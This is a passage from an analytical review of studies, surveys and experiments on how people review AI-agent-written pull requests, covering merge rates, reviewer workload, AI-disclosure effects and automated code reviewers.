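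Human participation also varies between projects. Duma and colleagues compared agents' PRs with human-written ones in repositories where the dataset has both, and people took part in 30.1% of the agents' PRs and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Low visible participation was therefore normal in these projects, regardless of who wrote the code. Subtracting these agent PRs from the total leaves about 24,000 in other repositories, and people took part in only 10% of those.

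Many of those projects may have had no second person to review changes. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Raida and Hou, who sorted 25,264 agent PRs from mid-2025 by who worked on them and who reviewed them. Usually one developer did both. By contrast, the organizations that Bodkin and colleagues studied include large companies.

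The choice of agents also matters. Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 PRs, or 65%. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that 42.9% of Codex's PRs merged within a minute of being opened, compared with 1% or less for Devin and Copilot. A minute leaves little time to review a change on GitHub. Some developers had probably looked at the code in Codex before opening the PR, and others may not have looked at it at all. Across all agents, 28.3% of PRs merged this fast, so they could make up almost half of the 61%.

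Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers a later sample of 230 merged agent PRs from May and June 2026, in repositories owned by organizations or with at least ten stars. Of these PRs, 55.7% had a human reviewer, which is between the earlier figures. The share was 87.5% for Cursor and 33.3% for Claude Code, but with so few PRs the differences between agents could easily be chance.

Estimates of human review differ widely even within the AIDev dataset. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) starts with 11,048 closed agent PRs from repositories with at least 500 stars. It removes 1,249 that had no human comments and calls the other 9,799, or 89%, "human-reviewed". More popular projects probably review more, but that can hardly explain a rise from 16% to 89%. The filter may have removed only PRs whose comments all came from bots and kept those with no comments at all.

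Despite equal participation, people's comments also differed in content. In the repositories with both kinds of PR, 26% of human comments on agents' PRs were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written PRs. Excluding these and a smaller number of commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent PR and 0.74 per human-written PR. The 0.43 includes some comments that involve no scrutiny, since Duma and colleagues also count remarks like "thanks" as human review. On the other hand, the excluded instructions can contain a reviewer's judgment that the code is wrong. More fundamentally, the person commenting may have given the agent its task, which makes them closer to a co-author than to an independent reviewer.

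### Merged, rejected or abandoned

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), summarizing earlier AIDev research, reports that agents' PRs have a lower acceptance rate than human-written ones from the same popular repositories. The size of the gap depends on whether PRs merged within a minute are counted. Dao and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 68.7% of agents' PRs when these instant merges were excluded. Including them would raise the rate to about 78%. The lower figure is a better measure of how agents' work fares when somebody has time to object to it.

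Comparisons with human-written PRs also leave out many of the projects where agents are most active. *VeeReview* (2026) tried to match 3,760 agent PRs with human-written ones from the same repositories and found no eligible candidate for 2,194 of them. A study limited to the rest describes repositories where people still write a good share of the code.

The process looks fairly similar for agent and human-written PRs that get merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares 2,275 of each and finds that most differences are small in practice. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. The company with the PR target saw no increase in rounds, perhaps because its PR authors checked and corrected the agents' code before asking a colleague to read it. An outside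 maintainer is more likely to be the first person to check the code.

Reviewers' effort is wasted when nobody acts on their feedback. Dao and colleagues call this "ghosting" and count a PR as ghosted if it received human feedback, had no new commit for more than 14 days and was rejected. They describe agents in their abstract as frequently failing when a change needs revision, but only 3.8% of the 2,364 PRs with human feedback, or about 90, met their definition of ghosting. The count excludes stale PRs that nobody had closed, so the real number is somewhat higher.

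Abandonment by reviewers appears to be more common. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes a manual study of rejected agent PRs in which it was one of the main reasons for rejection, along with duplicates and failed builds or tests. In a second study, most rejected PRs closed without any inline comments, so it's impossible to tell from the public record whether a maintainer read the code and disliked it or never opened it.

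## What reviewers say in surveys

Logs don't show how closely someone read a change or what made it hard to review, so researchers have also asked reviewers. The largest of these studies, by Newman and colleagues, took place at a multinational software company. They don't name it, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

The researchers started with 24 interviews. They chose 17 of the interviewees for their heavy review loads in two very large repositories. They then turned the main themes into an anonymous survey, open from July 29 to August 21, 2026. They emailed 28,130 people, chosen at random from those who had commented on the company's code platform in the previous six weeks, and used 2,590 responses, including partial ones.

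The median respondent reported spending 6–10 hours a week on review, or 15–25% of a 40-hour week, but the paper gives no earlier figure for comparison. The closest evidence of a change is that 34% of 616 respondents, when asked how they had adapted, said they were allocating more time to review.

### What got worse, stayed the same and improved

Respondents rated how often they ran into each of 21 problems. Those who had reviewed code professionally before AI-assisted authoring also compared the present with that time. To keep the survey short, the researchers showed each person only some of the comparisons, so each comparison in the table below has 242 to 317 answers.

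| Problem | At least half the time now | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PR was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
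| The PR lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The PR was merged without a review the respondent wanted to give | 15% | 19% | 14% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author's changes didn't address the reviewer's comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

The increases in the first five rows and the decreases in the last two are statistically significant, but the results for testing and missed reviews are not. In a separate question, 56% said keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier.

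While 49% said that code authors were more often unable to explain a change, 26% said this happened less often. Only 24% ran into the problem at least half the time, so for many of those who saw an increase, it may have gone from rare to occasional. The evidence for an increase is also weaker than the percentages suggest. With at least 242 people answering, such a split would almost never arise by chance, yet the paper's p-value is 0.03. The test gives more weight to stronger answers, so the people who saw less of this problem probably answered more emphatically than those who saw more of it.

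The even split on testing may hide a change in the quality of tests. Interviewees complained about AI-written tests that checked nothing important or merely matched the code they were meant to check. A PR with such a test may look adequately tested. One interviewee also suggested that more PRs now include tests and descriptions.

The flat result for missed reviews doesn't show that human review coverage held steady. Respondents could count only the PRs they had wanted to review, and an overloaded reviewer may be glad to have one fewer. They also had to notice that they had missed a review, and one interviewee usually realized only in hindsight that a change had been merged without the review it needed.

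The interviews and the survey gave conflicting results on some questions. Interviewees described authors who repeated old mistakes and passed review comments to an AI tool without understanding them, but survey respondents said that repeated mistakes and ignored comments had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads see these problems more often than the average developer does.

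If so, the survey is the better guide to the typical reviewer, but perhaps not to the typical review. Suppose nine people each review two PRs a week and a tenth person reviews 30. A problem that affects only the tenth person's reviews will show up in 10% of survey answers but more than 60% of reviews (30 of 48).

### Less line-by-line reading and less mentoring

Most reviewers (71%) also agreed that they now focus more on higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More reviewers agreed than disagreed that they put more effort into checking that a PR addresses the right problem (56% to 15%) and that authors discuss the design with them less before submitting (44% to 20%).

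Newman and colleagues see the shift toward design partly as a benefit, because AI tools can fix small errors before a person looks at the code. They also think the volume of work forces reviewers to make this shift. The survey answers can't separate the two causes, since someone who has stopped reading every line could truthfully report a new focus on design. One interviewee "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line". In the survey, 53% reported less patience and focus for review than before, and 56% found it more mentally draining.

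Most respondents (62%) said that reviews felt less like opportunities for mentoring, while 19% disagreed. They were divided on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. Several interviewees still relied on review to understand the codebase. One didn't want to hand reviews over to an agent because reviewing was their main way of following what was happening in the product.

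Several interviewees used to decide how carefully to read a PR partly by who had written it. One now felt obliged to examine every change as if an intern had written it, because a trusted colleague might not have looked closely at the AI's code. Others described pressure from PR authors and managers. One mentioned an expectation to merge three PRs a week, a milder target than that of the company that set out to double its output.

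Respondents could pick the two measures that helped most from those they had used or seen in use. The most popular, picked by 27%, was having authors review their own changes before submitting them. Only 11% picked assigning more people or hours to review. These shares favor common measures, so it's fairer to divide each by the share of respondents who had encountered the measure. That gives about two-thirds for self-review (27% out of 41%) and about one-third for extra people or hours (11% out of 31%).

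Reviewers at this company thus seem to value better-prepared changes more than extra help with reading them. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how helpful people thought self-review was, so their results don't show whether it shortens the queue.

### Nonresponse and memory

The response rate was 9%, so the results could be badly off if people with complaints were more likely to answer. If people who found that keeping up had become harder were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true split would be about 39% harder and 31% easier, instead of 56% and 22%. The direction would reverse only if they were more than two and a half times as likely to respond as people who found it easier. Reversing the result on oversized PRs would take a ratio above 4.6, but 1.9 would be enough for the result on authors who can't explain their changes.

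The sample also leaves out some of the least engaged reviewers. The researchers drew it from people who had recently posted comments, so it excludes anyone who approved changes but never commented during those six weeks.

Every comparison with the time before AI depends on respondents' memories, which makes it less reliable. The questions set no common starting date, so one person may have thought back to 2022 and another to 2025. Talk of AI flooding code review may also have made the earlier period seem calmer than it was. But if that bias explained all the results, respondents should have said nearly everything had become worse, and they didn't. Newman and colleagues don't discuss nonresponse or memory among the study's limitations.

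### People who review AI-authored pull requests

*Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, both published in October 2026 by Rahman, Alam and two colleagues, are not independent evidence because they draw on the same survey of 239 respondents from 31 countries. The researchers define an AI-authored PR as one that the reviewer perceives as mostly or substantially AI-generated.

The researchers recruited open-source developers by email, including some who had commented in repositories with agents' PRs, and advertised on LinkedIn. Even if all 261 responses had come from the roughly 3,900 email addresses they collected, the response rate would be under 7%. Half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored PRs, so the answers reflect the experience of people who see a lot of them.

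In this group, 77.8% said they had more PRs to review since AI-authored PRs became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter described low-effort AI-generated PRs from newcomers as a major problem.

Many reviewers decide whether an AI-authored PR is worth their time before they read it closely. About two-thirds want automated tests or checks to pass first, and 65% are more likely to postpone or skip a PR with a vague or generic AI-written description. About 13% review AI-authored PRs last.

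The respondents also said they approve such changes on different grounds. For human-written PRs, the most common reason to feel ready to approve, chosen by 41%, was that tests covered the risky behavior. For AI-authored PRs, only 24% chose tests, while 55% said they had to be able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 44% would block an AI-authored PR until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

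Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities by how much time they spend on each. Running the code locally rose from seventh for human-written PRs to fifth for AI-authored ones (average rank 5.98 versus 4.91). Understanding the author's intent from the description fell from first to fourth. Writing feedback fell from sixth to last, which fits the decline in mentoring at Newman and colleagues' company.

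These ranks don't show whether reviewing an AI-authored PR takes longer. The eight ranks always add up to 36, so one activity can move up only if another moves down. For example, a reviewer might spend ten minutes reading the description and two minutes running the code for a human-authored PR, but three minutes reading and four minutes running the code for an AI-authored one. Running the code would move ahead of reading the description, even though the two together would take five minutes less.

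The survey also makes the contrast between human and AI authors obvious to respondents. They always answered about human-written PRs first, and some of the wording for AI-authored PRs put more emphasis on human explanation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* therefore treats the gaps in willingness to accept a change as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

Respondents may also have described themselves as more welcoming than they are. Only 12.6% said they would close newcomers' PRs that looked like unedited AI output. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of projects' AI policies in which closing PRs aggressively was the most common countermeasure. It also cites a study of 294 repositories in which one-time contributors' merge rate fell 18% below what the researchers estimated it would have been without AI-generated contributions. That fall doesn't prove reviewers were harsher,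 because the contributions may have become worse.

### Industry surveys

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is based on an online survey of 1,149 developers from October 2025. According to the company's summary, 38% said that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing their colleagues' code, and only 48% said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it. The second figure lends some support to reviewers' complaints about authors, since people are more likely to hide their own carelessness than to invent it. Sonar sells code-checking tools and uses the same summary to promote them, reporting fewer AI-caused outages among their users.

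Harness, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, and the engineering publication LeadDev surveyed 500 engineering leaders for *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026). Of these leaders, 57% reported human review of every line of AI-generated code, which LeadDev describes as a requirement of their organizations. Leaders who set such a rule may not know how often a reviewer approves a long change after a quick look.

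Only 29% of these leaders reported spending more time on code review than before. That seems low compared with the reviewers' answers, but many engineering leaders review little code themselves. More PRs can also lead to longer queues and shallower reviews without increasing the time anyone spends reviewing.

DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, runs one of the field's best-known annual surveys. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarizes the September 2025 report as showing that AI improves throughput but often increases instability. Throughput here means how quickly and how often a team delivers changes to users, not PRs per developer. Instability is roughly how often releases fail or need unplanned repairs.

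Respondents estimate both measures for their own teams and also describe their own use of AI, so DORA's results are correlations between answers from the same people. Enthusiasm for AI could make delivery feel faster, but it should not make releases seem less reliable, so it is less likely to explain the instability result. TechTarget (2025) reports that AI use was associated with slower delivery in the 2024 survey but not in 2025, while the link with instability remained. Still, teams under pressure to ship may both adopt AI sooner and break more releases.

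Neither measure is about review, but in *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey suggest that developers spend much of the time they save on writing code on checking it, which may help explain why speed and instability rise together. They base this on 1,110 written comments from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025. Engineers complained about the effort of checking for all ten uses of AI examined, but Baolin and Harvey don't report what share of them did so.

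DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months of adoption before output rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Surveys taken during those months could make AI's effects look worse than they later prove.

### Comparing the answers with logs

None of these surveys links people's answers to their own review records, so the best available check is to compare their answers with logs collected elsewhere.

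Other data support several of the survey answers. Nearly every set of logs shows more PRs to review. PRs also got larger at the company with the PR target, which fits the complaints about size, although Chen and Stratton's August estimate showed no significant increase across firms. Awan found that descriptions became longer, which gives some support to reviewers' view that they have improved, though longer descriptions aren't always better. Duma and colleagues found that many human comments on agents' PRs were instructions to an AI tool, which fits with reviewers saying that reviews feel less like mentoring.

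Nearly half of Newman and colleagues' respondents said their reviews more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, so some of the lighter reading at that company was not by choice. Logs can't show this kind of motive, so the fall in comments per line in open-source projects may or may not be due to reviewers sensibly skipping generated files.

The share of respondents who say they would block a PR over unresolved doubts more than doubles when the author is an AI. This strictness is only partly visible in logs. Agents' PRs wait longer and are accepted less often, as one would expect if reviewers were stricter with them. But at the company with the PR target, AI-labelled PRs were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew only slightly more comments. Respondents may be describing how they review when they have time.

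The leaders' claim that people review every line is even harder to reconcile with the logs. At the company with the PR target, many PRs got no human review or only an approval without comment. That company may not have required people to review every line, but logs from a company that did would record only whether someone approved each change, not whether they read all of it.

Platform logs don't reliably record fatigue, impatience, an author's failure to understand the code, or whether someone ran the code on their own machine. Researchers could compare the reported weekly hours with activity data like those Heilman and colleagues used, but Newman and colleagues couldn't do this for individual respondents because their survey was anonymous. Anonymity may also have made people more willing to admit to reviews they weren't proud of.

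## Controlled experiments on checking AI-written code

In the logs and surveys, changes weren't randomly assigned to AI or human authors. At the company with the PR target, AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer to get through human review, but they may have been harder changes. An experiment can rule out that explanation by showing several hundred people the same code and randomly choosing which of them to tell that an AI helped write it. Any difference between the two groups' reviews then comes from the label or from chance.

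Most trials of AI coding tools, however, have measured how long programmers take to write code. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers built a small web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot finished more than 50% faster. The trial did not measure how long a colleague would need to check the server's code.

### METR's trial and its follow-up

METR's 2025 trial, which many articles wrongly credit to LinearB, comes only slightly closer to measuring review. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

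The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the trial found that it increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial timed the person doing the task, so the 19% includes their own checking of the AI's code but not a colleague's review.

The developers believed afterward that AI had saved them 20% of their time, almost 40 points away from this slowdown. That gap is also a reason to be careful with surveys. When METR (2026) later asked people how much AI had sped up their work, the median answer was a factor of three. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the speedups they reported.

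A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered its results unreliable, mainly because a growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Among the developers who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

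In a hypothetical example, a developer has nine tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

In the raw data, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is distinguishable from zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger because of the missing people and tasks. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took. METR is now changing the design. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools, not necessarily to current ones.

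### Telling reviewers that an AI was involved

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the experiments on reviewers. In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four short pieces of code. The description of each piece included a randomly assigned sentence disclosing whether the author had used AI.

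The disclosure had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. The estimated penalty to the author's competence rating was 0.03 standard deviations, and the 95% interval excludes a penalty above 0.13. An earlier experiment at a large Chinese technology company, summarized by Butler and colleagues, found a penalty of about 0.3, but it came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of participants used AI to write code.

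Some participants may have missed the AI disclosure. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written remarks on code with the disclosure and in 7 of 236 remarks on code without it, so at least a few noticed it, but the researchers never checked whether everyone had. They did ask for the code author's job level, which was on the screen, and only 48% of the answers were right. Butler and colleagues think participants were guessing the level from the quality of the code. But participants did respond to some information about authors, since they rated identical code higher when it was attributed to a principal engineer rather than a junior one.

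Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, eight in total, but the paper doesn't report how many bugs participants found or how long they took. The whole session, including questionnaires, was meant to last about half an hour. Some participants left no comments even on the buggy code. In a company's logs, such a review would look the same as a silent approval of good code. The researchers eventually required at least one comment.

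In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they read code. Participants had up to ten minutes per file to read four Python files, which averaged 77 lines. People had written all the code before tools like Copilot and ChatGPT came out, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given segment with the label and others saw it without.

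Participants looked longer at labelled code. The label added about 5 seconds (a third) on one six-line segment and about 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line segment. The jumps between the points where their eyes rested were no shorter, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants were equally thorough with and without the label. That is debatable, since they also cite research in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. The researchers planted faults in all four files but didn't count how many of them participants found, so the experiment can't show whether looking longer helped people find faults.

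Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the code and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants used that prompt in their review. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which could be useful whoever wrote the code. Seconds of extra reading also can't explain much of a 20% delay in reviews that last hours or days.

Students reacted more strongly. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the choices of 79 master's students and 14 professionals, who had up to 75 minutes for four real security flaws. For each flaw, they picked the better of two patches, both of which passed the relevant tests. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, although AI models had written both, and let them choose again.

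Participants abandoned their first choice 17% of the time when they believed an AI had written it and 6% of the time when they believed a person had. The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases whether they believed the author was an AI or a person. But even if they had shared the students' distrust of AI, they would be expected to switch in only about five of the AI cases, so the sample is too small to show that professionals don't share it.

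These results fit the records of the company with the PR target, where the AI label barely affected whether a change got a human review. They fit less well with the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which respondents were much more willing to block a change over an unresolved doubt if an AI had written it. However, those respondents were thinking of changes written mostly by AI, while the Microsoft engineers were judging a person who had used AI as an aid.

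### Giving reviewers an automated review to start from

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, varied the help reviewers received while keeping the code the same. They planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. Twenty-nine developers completed 72 reviews under three conditions: unaided, with a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), or with a review that correctly listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared this last review themselves but presented it as automated. The recorded reviews total more than 50 hours, an average of over 40 minutes each.

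Developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT raised. With its help they reported more minor problems than they did unaided, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. They also concentrated on the places the automated review had pointed out, whereas unaided reviewers commented on a much wider variety of places. A serious problem that the tool misses could therefore go unnoticed, because the person is less likely to look there.

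*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, still cites this experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. GPT-4's reviews are a poor guide to what current tools catch, but the results from the flawless review are more relevant today because that condition imitated a tool that nobody had in 2024. Even with the flawless review, developers saved no time, since they had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code.

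With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a time saving of several minutes. The developers were also new to the tool and had no reason to trust it. Someone who had seen it be right for six months would probably check less and finish sooner, but would also be more likely to miss its mistakes.

### Finding the faults in an agent's work

The reviewers Newman and colleagues surveyed thought it especially helpful when authors check their own changes before submitting them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this when an agent has written the code. The 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the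 other two.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average is weak evidence about defects in general. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers.

Lack of effort explains few of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond running the supplied checks, but what they did was often generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds, so a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they didn't understand it, and in four more they understood it but didn't manage a repair.

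Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the code and testing it again, so the difference doesn't mean that participants would have caught the other defects with five more minutes of reading. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

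After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. They then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks were relevant to the task. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since by then they knew the agent's code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would support Yu and colleagues' worry that reviewers get used to approving agents' work. However, the 11 cases come from six people, and participants who had not yet encountered a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of hidden defects. If alertness merely wore off, the rate should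 have fallen only to about 39%, not to 9%, so chance or some other difference probably exaggerated the effect.

Reviewers can also misjudge the checks. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what must be true at a given point. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall. These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to review less code by reading the AI's tests instead. They also fit what Newman and colleagues heard from interviewees, who complained about tests that check nothing important.

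### Changing the code later and learning to read it

Many review comments concern how easy the code will be to change, which an hour-long review experiment can't measure. *Echoes of AI* (2025) examined whether using an AI assistant to write code affected other developers who later modified it by hand. It made no clear difference to them. One subgroup showed at most a small sign of healthier code, and the paper suggests that developers skilled with AI assistants may make later changes easier for others.

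This result is mildly reassuring about assistants from around 2024–25, but it may not carry over to whole changes written by agents, because an assistant leaves a person in charge of each step. The paper also raises the concern that developers who rely too much on AI will understand their own systems less well, but its code measures can't settle that question.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Some developers, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, covering debugging, reading code and the underlying concepts.

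The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill closest to finding faults in review. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

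Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions averaged 65% or more, while those who relied on it to write or debug the code averaged under 40%. But participants chose how to use it, so this comparison isn't randomized, and each of the six usage patterns the researchers distinguish describes only a handful of people. More curious or capable developers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

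The quiz came right after the tasks and covered one unfamiliar library, so it doesn't show that experienced reviewers are losing skills they already have. But its results make it plausible that newcomers who learn a codebase mostly through AI will be weaker reviewers of it. Chen and Stratton found that people already familiar with the code do most reviews, so this effect could appear in a company's reviews years later.

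### What the experiments left out

| Experiment | Participants | Who really wrote the code | What the researchers varied | Did they score faults found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | 447 | Mostly material from older studies, one piece by AI | Disclosure of AI use, author's seniority | No |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 | People | AI label with a prompt | No |
| Iannone and colleagues | 93 | AI | Claimed author of the chosen patch | No |
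| Tufano and colleagues | 29 | Mostly people | Automated review given to the reviewer | Yes |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | AI agent, with planted defects | Hidden defect, visible defect or none | Yes |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 | AI | Correctness of assertions, explanations | Yes |

None of these experiments compared how well people review real AI-written and human-written versions of the same change. Some varied the stated author and others scored faults, but none did both. They therefore can't show whether reviewers miss more faults in AI-written code than in a colleague's.

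The tasks were also small. Participants read a few dozen to a few hundred lines in a session of about an hour, usually in code they had never seen. A reviewer at work may know the system well but face a change spread over 20 files. Several experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to see, so the share that people catch could have risen or fallen.

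The most serious omission is that none of these experiments varied how many changes a reviewer had to get through. Participants had no queue of other changes, no colleague waiting for approval and no target for merged PRs. These pressures could explain why silent approvals grew so much faster than commented reviews at the company that doubled its output. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes formal research on how developers oversee agents as still lacking.

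Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could plant faults in four changes, then give half of a group of reviewers two hours to review those four and the other half two hours to review the same four plus eight others. The difference between the shares of planted faults that the two halves found would be a direct estimate of how much the extra volume lowers the detection rate.

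## Whether automated reviewers relieve human reviewers

Automated reviewers are an obvious remedy when people have too many changes to read, and software teams have adopted them quickly. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports the total for one such tool. At the company with the PR target, automated review soon overtook human review. The tools' adoption is easier to measure than their effect on human reviewers' workload.

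### What the tools do, and three effects they could have

A typical tool starts when an author opens a PR. According to *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), it collects the changed lines, the surrounding code and information about dependencies within the repository. A language model then looks for problems. Some tools filter out likely false alarms or rank the problems by severity before they post a summary or comments on particular lines. Atlassian uses a separate machine-learning model to choose which of its tool's draft comments to post. A person usually still approves the PR, although the company with the PR target began to automate that too.

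People also use AI privately while they review. Of the respondents Newman and colleagues asked about this, 79% used it to understand a PR, and 46% had it draft comments and then chose which to post. A quarter used it to decide which changes in a PR deserved attention, and 23% let it post comments automatically, without edits.

These tools could reduce the human workload by replacing some of the reading. They could also increase it, either because people have to deal with the tool's comments or because quick feedback attracts more submissions. Suppose a reviewer gets N PRs a week and needs h minutes for each. The tool saves s minutes of reading per PR, its comments take c minutes to check, and submissions grow by a fraction g. The weekly workload is then

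N × (1 + g) × (h − s + c).

A reviewer who handles 20 PRs at 30 minutes each spends 600 minutes on review. If the tool saves 6 minutes per PR but handling its comments takes 3, the total falls to 540. A 10% rise in submissions would then raise the total to 594, removing nearly all of the savings.

### Copilot's reviewer in open-source projects

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, looked for these effects after GitHub released a public preview of its Copilot reviewer in February 2025. All three also worked on the study of Copilot's 2021 preview. They followed 2,591 maintainers, the people who review and merge changes in open-source projects, from March 2024 to February 2026. The projects were written mainly in Python and had at least 100 stars. Copilot reviewed PRs for 689 of the maintainers at some point. The difference-in-differences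 analysis used the other 1,902 as controls, along with any of the 689 whom Copilot had not reached yet.

The paper reports that maintainers reviewed about 10% more PRs after Copilot's first appearance, with human submissions up 8% and bot submissions up 5%. Because many maintainers had no PRs in a given month, the researchers added one to each count before taking logarithms. The 5% is therefore the growth in one plus the number of bot PRs. The table converts the estimates into ordinary quantities, starting from the sample's average on the logarithmic scale.

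| For a typical maintainer | Paper's estimate | Sample average | With the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRs reviewed a month | +10% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Of these, submitted by people | +8% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Of these, submitted by bots | +5% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Review comments per PR | +14% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Lines added per human PR | −14% | 87 | 75 |
| Files changed per human PR | −34% | 4.9 | 2.9 |

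Bot submissions therefore grew by about two-thirds, but they started so low that the typical maintainer got one extra bot PR every 17 months. A busy maintainer who reviewed 20 human PRs a month would get about 1.7 more. Human PRs also became smaller, and the typical number multiplied by the typical size is about 115 added lines a month both before and after. This rough calculation suggests that people may have split a similar amount of code into more PRs.

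The rise in comments per PR may include Copilot's own comments, since the paper's definition doesn't exclude them. Maintainers would still have to read them, though.

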